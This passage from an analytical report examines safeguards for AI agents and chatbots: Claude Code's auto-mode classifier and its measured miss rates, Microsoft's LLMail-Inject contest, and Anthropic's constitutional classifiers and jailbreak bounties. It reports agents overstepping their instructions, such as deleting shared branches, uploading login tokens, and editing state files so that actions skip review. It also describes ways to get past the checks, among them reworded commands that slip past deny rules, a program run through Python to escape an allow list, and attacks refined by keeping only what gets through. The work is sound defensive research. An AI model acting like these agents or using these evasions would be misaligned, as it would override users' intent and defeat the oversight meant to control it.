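Mediasat reports that the system now generates more than 1,000 attack variants a day for each engineer, over 30 times as many as an engineer could produce by hand. Generating more attacks doesn't necessarily make them stronger, and AutoDojo's generated attacks were weaker than a fixed set against an unprotected model. Live Hindustan's (2026) Hindi-language report on the simulated web notes that Google hasn't disclosed how often its agent passed the tests.

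## Claude Code's auto mode: a model that approves another model's actions

Anthropic has published several error rates for the critic in Claude Code, its coding agent, while Google has published none for the similar critic in Chrome's browsing agent. Claude Code works on a developer's own computer, where one bad command can delete files or send a password to a stranger. In Manual mode, it asks the user before it runs most commands or changes a file. In auto mode, a second model called the *classifier* decides for the user whether to allow these actions.

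Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview for Team plan customers. In August 2026 the mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and later versions made it the default on every plan.

### Approval fatigue

Progent, CaMeL and Chrome's agent send some of their hardest decisions to a person, which helps only if the person reads the question. *Approval fatigue* sets in when people see so many harmless prompts that they approve the next one without reading it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts. The figure in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) is 97 per cent.

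A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless. Users do object to some of what they read, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands skip the approval prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the permission checks.

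Most of Anthropic's examples involve an overeager agent rather than an attacker. In its internal incident log, agents deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch such overreach and honest mistakes, and expects it to block the same actions when a planted instruction causes them.

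### "Clean up old branches"

Programmers use Git to keep versions of their code. A branch is a separate line of work, with a local copy on the developer's machine and often a remote copy on a server shared with colleagues. In one incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

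In auto mode, Claude Code puts each action through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies decides. Anthropic sets out the order in its documentation:

| Check | What it does | Effect on the branch deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and an allow rule lets it through | None, if no rule mentions the command |
| Built-in exemptions | Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit files inside the project folder | None, because this is a shell command |
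| Classifier | A model compares the action with its block rules and the user's messages | Block |

The first two checks are ordinary code, with exceptions that keep them from becoming loopholes. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because a short script can do nearly anything. Edits to sensitive files, including Git's internal files and Claude Code's own settings, also go to the classifier, even when the files are inside the project.

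Like Policy-as-Prompt, auto mode relies on a model, the classifier, to apply rules written in English. More than twenty default rules block actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, switching off logs and running code from unknown sources. A list of exceptions permits routine steps, and a description of the environment specifies which servers and repositories to trust. By default, the classifier trusts only the current project and its repository.

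Anthropic's reasons for blocking the branch deletion are that the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. A specific request can change the decision. In its configuration guide, Anthropic says that "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, which overwrites shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In a run with no user present, the action stays blocked and the agent continues.

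### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the tool results. In the branch case, the classifier would receive the request and the delete command, but not the list of branches or any assurance from the agent that they were all abandoned.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already implicitly approved the action. It removes tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them, which is also why Chrome isolates its critic from web pages. The classifier can often judge an action without either. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, the classifier sees only the attempt to send them, which the user never requested.

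Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs on its collection of real overeager actions. The classifier performed worse when it also received the agent's prose and tool results, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to process and gives the agent's framing more influence. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic reports no figures for this comparison.

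Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it can't check some of the facts an action depends on. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. If a user asks the agent to delete every branch merged before June, the classifier can read the branch names in the command but can't check when they were merged.

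Since the first release, Anthropic has restored some of the classifier's context. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks what would be lost and gives the classifier the result. An attacker can't easily exploit this short report because ordinary code produces it. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions, which is riskier. Anthropic doesn't let a project's settings files change the classifier's rules, because a downloaded repository could then supply its own exceptions. The same repository could contain a CLAUDE.md, so an outsider's text may still reach the classifier. The risk depends on how much authority the classifier gives that text.

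A separate *probe* scans tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like a planted instruction, the probe adds a warning but still passes the result on. An attacker would have to get past the probe, redirect the agent and get it to propose an action that the classifier accepts. Anthropic concedes that an injection that hijacks the agent may also get past the classifier, which has to read commands written by the hijacked agent.

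The user's messages carry the most authority. *Ajar* recorded auto mode's verdicts on particular tool calls by using the system prompt to make the agent propose them. When the same instruction was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. This fits the design, in which a specific request from the user overrides most block rules. A developer who pastes an incoming email into the user's message may therefore give the sender the user's authority.

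The same problem arises when Claude Code delegates work to another agent. The first agent's instruction looks to the second like a message from the user, which is how a planted instruction passed between CaMeL agents. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with the real user's request. It reviews the second agent's actions again at the end, but if it finds a problem then, it only adds a warning to the report.

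### A second stage that can only release

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a yes or no without any written reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the second runs only occasionally.

Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

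| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about twenty but more than doubles the misses. It reviews only actions that the first stage flagged, so it can release those actions but can't catch any that the first stage missed.

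Consider 1,000 harmless actions and 1,000 overeager ones. The first stage flags 85 of the harmless actions, and the second releases 81 of them, or about 95 per cent. The first stage also flags 934 of the overeager actions, and the second releases 104, or about 11 per cent. If *m* is the first stage's miss rate and *r* is the share of caught dangerous actions that the second stage releases, then:

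```
final miss rate = m + (1 − m) × r
                = 0.066 + 0.934 × 0.111
                ≈ 0.17
```

Even with a perfect second stage (*r* = 0), the miss rate would be 6.6 per cent. By contrast, layers that can each veto an action reduce misses but add false alarms.

Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would stop about 93 of them and block roughly 8,500 harmless actions. With both stages, auto mode would stop 83 dangerous actions and block about 400 harmless ones. Users would probably switch off the first stage if it ran alone, because it would make the agent start again so often.

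The 17 per cent is itself uncertain. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The 52 actions are also ones that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same set, which may flatter the 6.6 per cent. (That figure isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.)

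In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed the drawbacks. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been bypassing all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

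### Paid testers on the same commands

For the August announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

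| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. If both had reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have caught 89.6 per cent, only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone. As the testers tired, their rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

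The gap is too large to be chance, but the setting probably widened it. Testers had no code of their own to lose, and they may have assumed that no command could do real damage in a test environment. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which made them easier for the classifier to catch than the consent problems behind most of its misses. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure either reviewer's false-positive rate. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 1,053 trials are much better evidence about the testers than about the classifier.

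Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the work. It also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show which mode produces more harm overall.

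### Attack tests that Anthropic commissioned

Anthropic asked Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic harmful actions into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

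Part of that improvement comes from attacks that Anthropic had seen, but Apollo also kept a separate set hidden. On the hidden set, the stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. If the earlier version missed 12 per cent of the hidden set as well, the new rate would be 0.5 × 12 + 0.02 × 88, or nearly 8 per cent. So the gain seems to carry over to attacks of a similar kind. Anthropic doesn't describe a further round in which Apollo designed new attacks against the stronger version.

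Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested indirect prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in Claude Code and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which has a comparable setting called Auto-review. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as a data leak or a fraudulent payment.

| Agent | Attack success: checks bypassed | Attack success: auto mode or Auto-review |
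|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero success rate is weak evidence that auto mode works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09 per cent covers the same three models, it means 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had at most two attacks to stop. The test gives better evidence about OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, which cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 137 to 42 out of 720, or by about 70 per cent.

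Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison. The results therefore show how well attacks built for one model work on others, not what an attacker could do by studying the current models and their reviewers. Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs supplied, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic adds that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test, which could change its result.

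Anthropic published or commissioned all of the August evidence and had an interest in making auto mode the default. The hidden test sets reduce the risk that it tuned the classifier to the test cases, but Anthropic still chose what to test and what to report.

Later that month, the security researcher Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main version worked in three of five runs, and that a second version worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger cautioned that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. The results still show that an attack built for Claude Code can succeed where 72 ready-made scenarios failed.

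### Ambiguous requests

Auto mode's worst results come from a test with no attacker. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal is clear but its limits are not. The requests cover four kinds of maintenance work: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. Within each kind, the requests vary in how precisely they name the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the environment is.

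Ji and colleagues gave the requests to Claude Code in auto mode and examined the 253 actions that changed something. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the overall counts and explains that Claude Opus judged whether each action was authorised, with people checking its judgements. The overall counts and the published rates together give this breakdown:

| Route | Unauthorised actions | Of these, blocked | Authorised actions | Of these, blocked |
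|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewed by the classifier | 91 | 27 | 69 | 22 |
| Edits inside the project, not reviewed | 51 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| Total | 142 | 27 | 111 | 22 |

Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81 per cent), partly because 51 of them never reached the classifier. Even a perfect classifier would therefore have missed 36 per cent of the unauthorised actions. When the expected command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often edited the files that recorded the system's state, and Claude Code permits such edits automatically. The miss rate was 93 per cent for the removal of old build files, where this workaround was most common.

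Anthropic exempts project edits because developers can review and undo them with Git. That argument is sound for source code but weaker for a file that another program reads and acts on immediately, since the damage may be done before anyone reviews the change. The test may exaggerate how often this happens, because many real systems keep their state on a server that the agent can reach only by running a command.

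Even among the actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 70 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32 per cent of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate to a different workload and don't regard the two figures as contradictory. Anthropic collected actions that someone had thought were wrong, while Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so an unauthorised command could look just like an authorised one.

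Two patterns in Machine Heart's summary support that explanation. Auto mode missed 94 per cent of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object and 78 per cent when it covered the widest range of objects. It also blocked 9 per cent of authorised actions in low-risk environments and 35 per cent in high-risk ones. The classifier seems to respond partly to how dangerous a command looks, which is a poor guide to whether the user permitted it. In some cases, the facts it needed may also have been in tool results it couldn't read.

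Other tests showed the same pattern. The classifier missed between 6 and 11 per cent of the synthetic leaks, Apollo's attacks and the testers' dangerous commands, most of which were harmful no matter who asked for them. Its miss rate was 17 per cent on real overreach and 70 per cent on deliberately ambiguous requests, where the right decision depends on what the user meant.

The stress test dates from April 2026 and used Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and made Sonnet 5 its default model, so the rate could be lower now. But auto mode's current order of checks still allows most project edits to be approved automatically.

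### The same reviewer in six products

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, tested security settings in six coding agents, including Claude Code. In October they reported that attack success rose from 29.2 per cent when a separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered approval requests to 95.6 per cent under "auto-approve". Auto-approve is different from auto mode because it skips approval altogether. The tests did not use Anthropic's classifier, and all six products ran GLM-5.2 as the agent.

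The experiment is still useful because it tests one reviewer, with fixed criteria, in six different products. In this table, utility is the share of checks on the legitimate task that the agent passed, and attack success is the share of checks for harmful effects that were positive.

| Product | Attack success: no approval | Attack success: Qwen reviewer | Utility: no approval | Utility: Qwen reviewer |
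|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex CLI | 96.7% | 81.7% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude Code | 100% | 43.3% | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| gptme | 100% | 45.0% | 97.7% | 66.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 100% | 3.3% | 96.9% | 94.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 86.7% | 1.7% | 93.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen Code | 90.0% | 0% | 94.6% | 50.0% |

The same reviewer stopped nearly every attack in Gemini CLI while barely affecting the work, but it stopped few attacks in Codex CLI. The products presumably differ in which actions they send for approval and in the information they give the reviewer. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode's results also depended on which actions were reviewed, with the exemption for project edits accounting for much of the miss rate. The table covers only two tasks with six harmful effects between them, each run ten times, so the percentages could change considerably with other tasks.

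Zhu and colleagues also tested fixed rules in Claude Code. Blocking network access reduced attack success from 100 per cent to zero, but utility fell from 93.6 to 65.5 per cent because some tasks needed the network. A list of forbidden commands reduced attack success from 40 to 5 per cent and slightly improved utility. Restricting which folders the agent could write to left attack success unchanged at 97.5 per cent. Each setting had its own tasks and attacks, so these figures can't be used to rank the rules against each other or against a reviewer.

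In another product, Qwen Code, a list of permitted commands stopped the agent from running a forbidden program directly, so the agent ran it through Python, which was on the list. Anthropic suspends broad permission rules in auto mode to prevent this kind of workaround.

Outside tests of auto mode often replace its most important part, the classifier model. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses auto mode as a baseline for a new approval system, but runs Anthropic's rules and prompt on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The baseline results therefore can't show how well the classifier that Anthropic's customers use performs.

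### Whether auto mode is a security boundary

In its guide to isolated environments, Anthropic calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". The classifier decides only whether a command runs, while an isolation boundary, such as a virtual machine, limits the files and servers the command can reach once it is running. If the classifier mistakenly approves a harmful command outside such a boundary, the command can do whatever the user's account permits. Anthropic warns users that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and recommends isolation as an extra layer when it runs unattended. It insists on isolation for the mode that bypasses permission checks.

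Anthropic uses less clear terms in its guide to configuring the classifier, where it calls one group of rules, `hard_deny`, "unconditional security boundaries". The default rule in this group forbids sending private data to outsiders. It is unconditional in that neither the user's consent nor any exception can override it. But the classifier still has to interpret the rule, which is written in English, so the rule fails whenever the classifier doesn't recognise an action as a leak.

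Instructions in the conversation are weaker still. If the user says "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block pushes. But it relies on rereading the conversation each time it checks an action, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the shortened version leaves out the instruction, the classifier no longer applies it.

Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the permission settings for an action that must never run. Ordinary code applies the rule before the classifier runs. The rule matches the command as written, so a rule against commands that begin with `git push` doesn't match a push with an option before the word `push`. The developer has to anticipate such variants or restrict the action somewhere else.

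Such a restriction works better on the server that stores the branches, because every deletion has to reach that server however the agent words the command. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, it connects to GitHub, which hosts the code, through a proxy. According to Anthropic, that proxy rejects every branch deletion. If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches in this setup, all the remote ones remain, including those that should be deleted.

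## Layered checks against people trying to break them

When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, its classifier and the GitHub proxy both check branch deletions. Developers layer checks this way so that one can catch what another misses. The second check adds less protection the more often both miss the same attacks.

Microsoft and Anthropic have both paid outsiders to attack layered defences. Microsoft's contest used an email assistant much like the one described at the start of this report, and Anthropic's used a chatbot meant to refuse to help people make weapons.

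### Two filters and fifty tries

Suppose an email assistant has two filters, and either can block a message. Each filter misses 10 per cent of hostile messages. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If they miss exactly the same messages, the second filter adds nothing and 10 per cent get through. Between these extremes, the joint miss rate depends on the correlation between the misses, written ρ:

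```
missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)
               = 0.01 + ρ × 0.09
```

An attacker usually needs only one success. If *q* is the joint miss rate and the attacker makes 50 independent tries, at least one gets through with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵⁰:

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | At least one success in 50 tries |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 39.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 94% |
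| 1 | 10% | 99.5% |

Adding a second filter whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's nearly halves the share of attacks that get through, but it barely lowers the chance that an attacker with 50 tries will succeed at least once. Even if the second filter is fully independent, that chance is still two in five. A weak second layer helps even less, as the paid testers would have if they had worked alongside auto mode's classifier.

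The table counts every message that gets through as one the assistant obeys, which overstates the danger. It also leaves out anything the attacker might learn from a failed try, which understates the danger.

Layers make an attacker fail more often before succeeding, and a provider can watch for those failures. If the filters together miss 10 per cent of attack messages, they block 9 on average before the first success, and this rises to 99 if they miss 1 per cent. The extra failures help only if the provider notices the pattern and the attacker can't spread the attempts over many accounts.

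### Microsoft's contest

Microsoft ran the LLMail-Inject contest with researchers from ISTA and ETH Zurich from December 2024 to February 2025. Contestants played a stranger who could send the user an email. They had to get the user's assistant to take a particular action that the user hadn't requested. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) lists four defences, which contestants faced one at a time and then all together:

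| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | A classifier reads the text and looks for planted instructions |
| TaskTracker | A classifier reads the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text, for signs that an email has diverted it from the user's task |
| LLM-as-a-judge | A language model judges whether an attack is present |
| Spotlighting | The application marks outside text so that the assistant can tell it from the user's instructions |

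Three layers of the full stack could detect an attack. The fourth, spotlighting, can't reject a message, but it made the assistant harder to mislead. The judge is what this report calls a critic.

The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with openly available weights, or GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini to prioritize instructions from the developer and user over those from elsewhere.

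The scenarios varied in how many emails the assistant read at once and whether the attack had to extract data from the inbox. In some, the attack could work only if the assistant retrieved the attacker's email through a search. A failed attempt therefore doesn't always mean that a defence worked, because the assistant may never have read the email.

The contest had 621 registered participants in 224 teams, who made 370,724 attempts, or about 1,650 per team. The published dataset, *LLMail-Inject* (2025), also covers a second round and contains 208,095 distinct attacks from 839 participants.

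Each combination of four scenarios, two models and five defence settings was a separate level, making 40 in total. The two best teams, one of which was a single person, each solved 36. Eight levels used the full stack, so each of these teams must have broken it in at least four of them.

A team needed only one success to solve a level, however many attempts it made. The scores therefore show that people who kept trying could beat the stack, but not what share of attacks it missed. The stack may have stopped nearly everything that most teams sent.

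### What a real attacker would see

Microsoft told contestants which defence each level used, so they could adapt their attacks to it. Contestants couldn't read the assistant's replies, though the winner wanted to, pointing out that a real attacker "would test on their own accounts first".

Someone who subscribes to the same email service can test attacks on their own mailbox, read everything the assistant writes and send the victim only the version that works. The victim then receives one hostile message rather than hundreds, so the provider has few failed attempts to notice. In this respect, the contest was harder for attackers than a real attack would be.

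In other respects, the contest was easier for attackers than targeting a commercial system. Contestants could fail thousands of times without consequences, whereas a commercial provider may not disclose its defences and can change them or close an account while an attacker is still experimenting.

Microsoft opened a second round in March 2025 with two of the earlier scenarios and stronger defences. It added a blocklist of messages that had succeeded in the first round and paraphrases of them. It also updated the judge's instructions and both classifiers, and reworded the system prompt and the user's request to discourage the assistant from following instructions in emails.

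*LLMail-Inject* reports that no team got past this improved stack when the assistant ran on GPT-4o mini. This is the contest's best result for layering, but Microsoft changed many things at once, so the result can't show which changes helped. Blocklists also work best against people who reuse old attacks.

### Attackers keep what gets through

Filters that seem independent on a fixed test set can fail together when an attacker chooses the messages. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 wordings against two filters whose misses are independent. Each filter misses 100 wordings, and 10 get past both. A developer who tested the pair on all 1,000 would report a joint miss rate of 1 per cent. But the attacker then reuses only those 10, so both filters miss every message.

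This selection changes the correlation as well. Suppose half of the hostile messages are random wordings and the other half are copies of those 10. Each filter now misses 55 per cent of the hostile messages, and both miss 50.5 per cent:

```
correlation = (0.505 − 0.55²) / (0.55 × 0.45)
            ≈ 0.82
```

The correlation has risen from 0 to 0.82 although neither filter has changed. An attacker who can tell which filter blocked a message will find the 10 faster, because they can fix one problem at a time.

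Filters can also share weaknesses from the start. A text classifier and a judging model may both accept a malicious email that resembles ordinary office mail. The simulated medical teams had a similar problem because every member read the same forged note. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that most of the published defences it tested were weak against adaptive attackers.

### Training classifiers from written rules

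Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks that get a chatbot to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attacker can read every answer, which the contestants who attacked the email assistant could not do.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds the two classifiers:

1. Developers write a constitution, a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden topics. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
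2. A model without safety training writes prompts and answers on both kinds of topic.
3. Software produces variations of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Developers train an input classifier on the prompts and an output classifier on the answers.

The output classifier scores the answer so far each time the chatbot writes a *token* (a word or part of one). If the score passes a threshold, the software stops the answer there.

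The constitution is a written policy that Anthropic uses to generate training examples for its classifiers. At run time, the trained classifiers classify each conversation, and no program applies the rules themselves. If Anthropic changes a rule, it has to generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found that the list of permitted topics is essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

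### The bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues focused on *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. An attack that works only occasionally is much less useful to an amateur, because making a weapon takes many steps and an amateur can't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure is "over 3,000". Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if a grading model found in it at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

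None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the best participant answered six questions across all their reports. Some of the higher scores may overstate the danger, because participants could gain marks with long answers full of general technical detail.

These classifiers refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is far too much for a real product. The bounty therefore shows how well a system can resist attack when its developers largely ignore false positives.

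An apparent universal jailbreak in one report was the result of a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer. The bank's support agent had a comparable fault, because its gate worked but some services never called it.

### What each classifier contributed

On a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty, Sharma and colleagues compared the chatbot with and without its layers:

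| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that remained after the input classifier. The comparison doesn't include the output classifier alone, so it can't show whether the two classifiers tend to miss the same attacks. Few attacks succeeded even without protection, probably because participants had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were no longer very harmful.

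Sharma and colleagues also estimated the chance that an attacker with partial success would complete a chain of steps. Based on their best participant, they assumed a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps in a chain is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. They present the model as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, because the strategy that works on one question works on nearly all the others.

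### One jailbreak in the public demonstration

Anthropic then built a more practical version from a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance. It also increased the computing required by 23.7 per cent. False refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions. The success rate of a set of generated jailbreaks fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

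In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded chatbot for a week. To succeed, participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the chatbot.

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days. If Anthropic had ended the demonstration then, it would have missed the four participants who answered them all on the sixth and seventh days. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

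Participants had an advantage over real attackers because they got automatic feedback on whether an answer contained enough harmful detail. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

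### Judging an answer together with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap shared by the two classifiers. The input classifier read only the prompt, and the output classifier read only the answer. Attackers found ways to make the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own, so both classifiers could miss the same attack.

Disguising an exchange also made the chatbot less capable. Two attacks of this kind reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because the size of the loss varied and attackers can probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

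Their solution is an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the prompt. AutoDefense instead hid the prompt from its reviewers.

An exchange classifier takes more computation to run, so Cunningham and colleagues tried two designs that need less. In a two-stage version, a small classifier screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a *probe*, a simple formula that multiplies each of the chatbot's internal values by a learned weight and adds up the results. The chatbot computes these values anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe averages its recent scores so that one odd token doesn't cut off a harmless answer.

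If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the software combines the two scores:

```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

Neither layer can block an escalated exchange on its own. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, but the whole system flagged only 0.05 per cent for refusal, so more than 99 per cent of the escalated exchanges were released. As in auto mode, the second stage can't catch anything the first stage didn't escalate.

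### Four versions under attack

Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack each version. In the table, a high-risk breach is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Computing cost is relative to the first version's.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Attempts per breach | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
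|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computing, which fell to less than a fortieth of what the exchange classifier used. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing needed to run the chatbot. The post also reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals, but that is measured against the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. Compared with the first version in the table, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate versions refused even less often.

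The large number of attempts makes the security evidence look stronger than it is. If the final version were as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. Pooling the last three versions gives better evidence for reading prompt and answer together. They had 8 breaches in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first version's rate. The comparison is still imperfect, because Anthropic changed half of the questions and the rewards between campaigns.

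Four attacks on the first version got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found these attacks reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours. No attack found through the bounty got all eight from the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

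The final version also withstood its bounty, with no universal jailbreak found in about 1,736 hours. Given what happened to the two-stage version, this is better evidence of how much effort such a jailbreak requires than of whether one exists. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026) reported an automated attack that got harmful information past Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and past the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.

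### Layers that read different evidence

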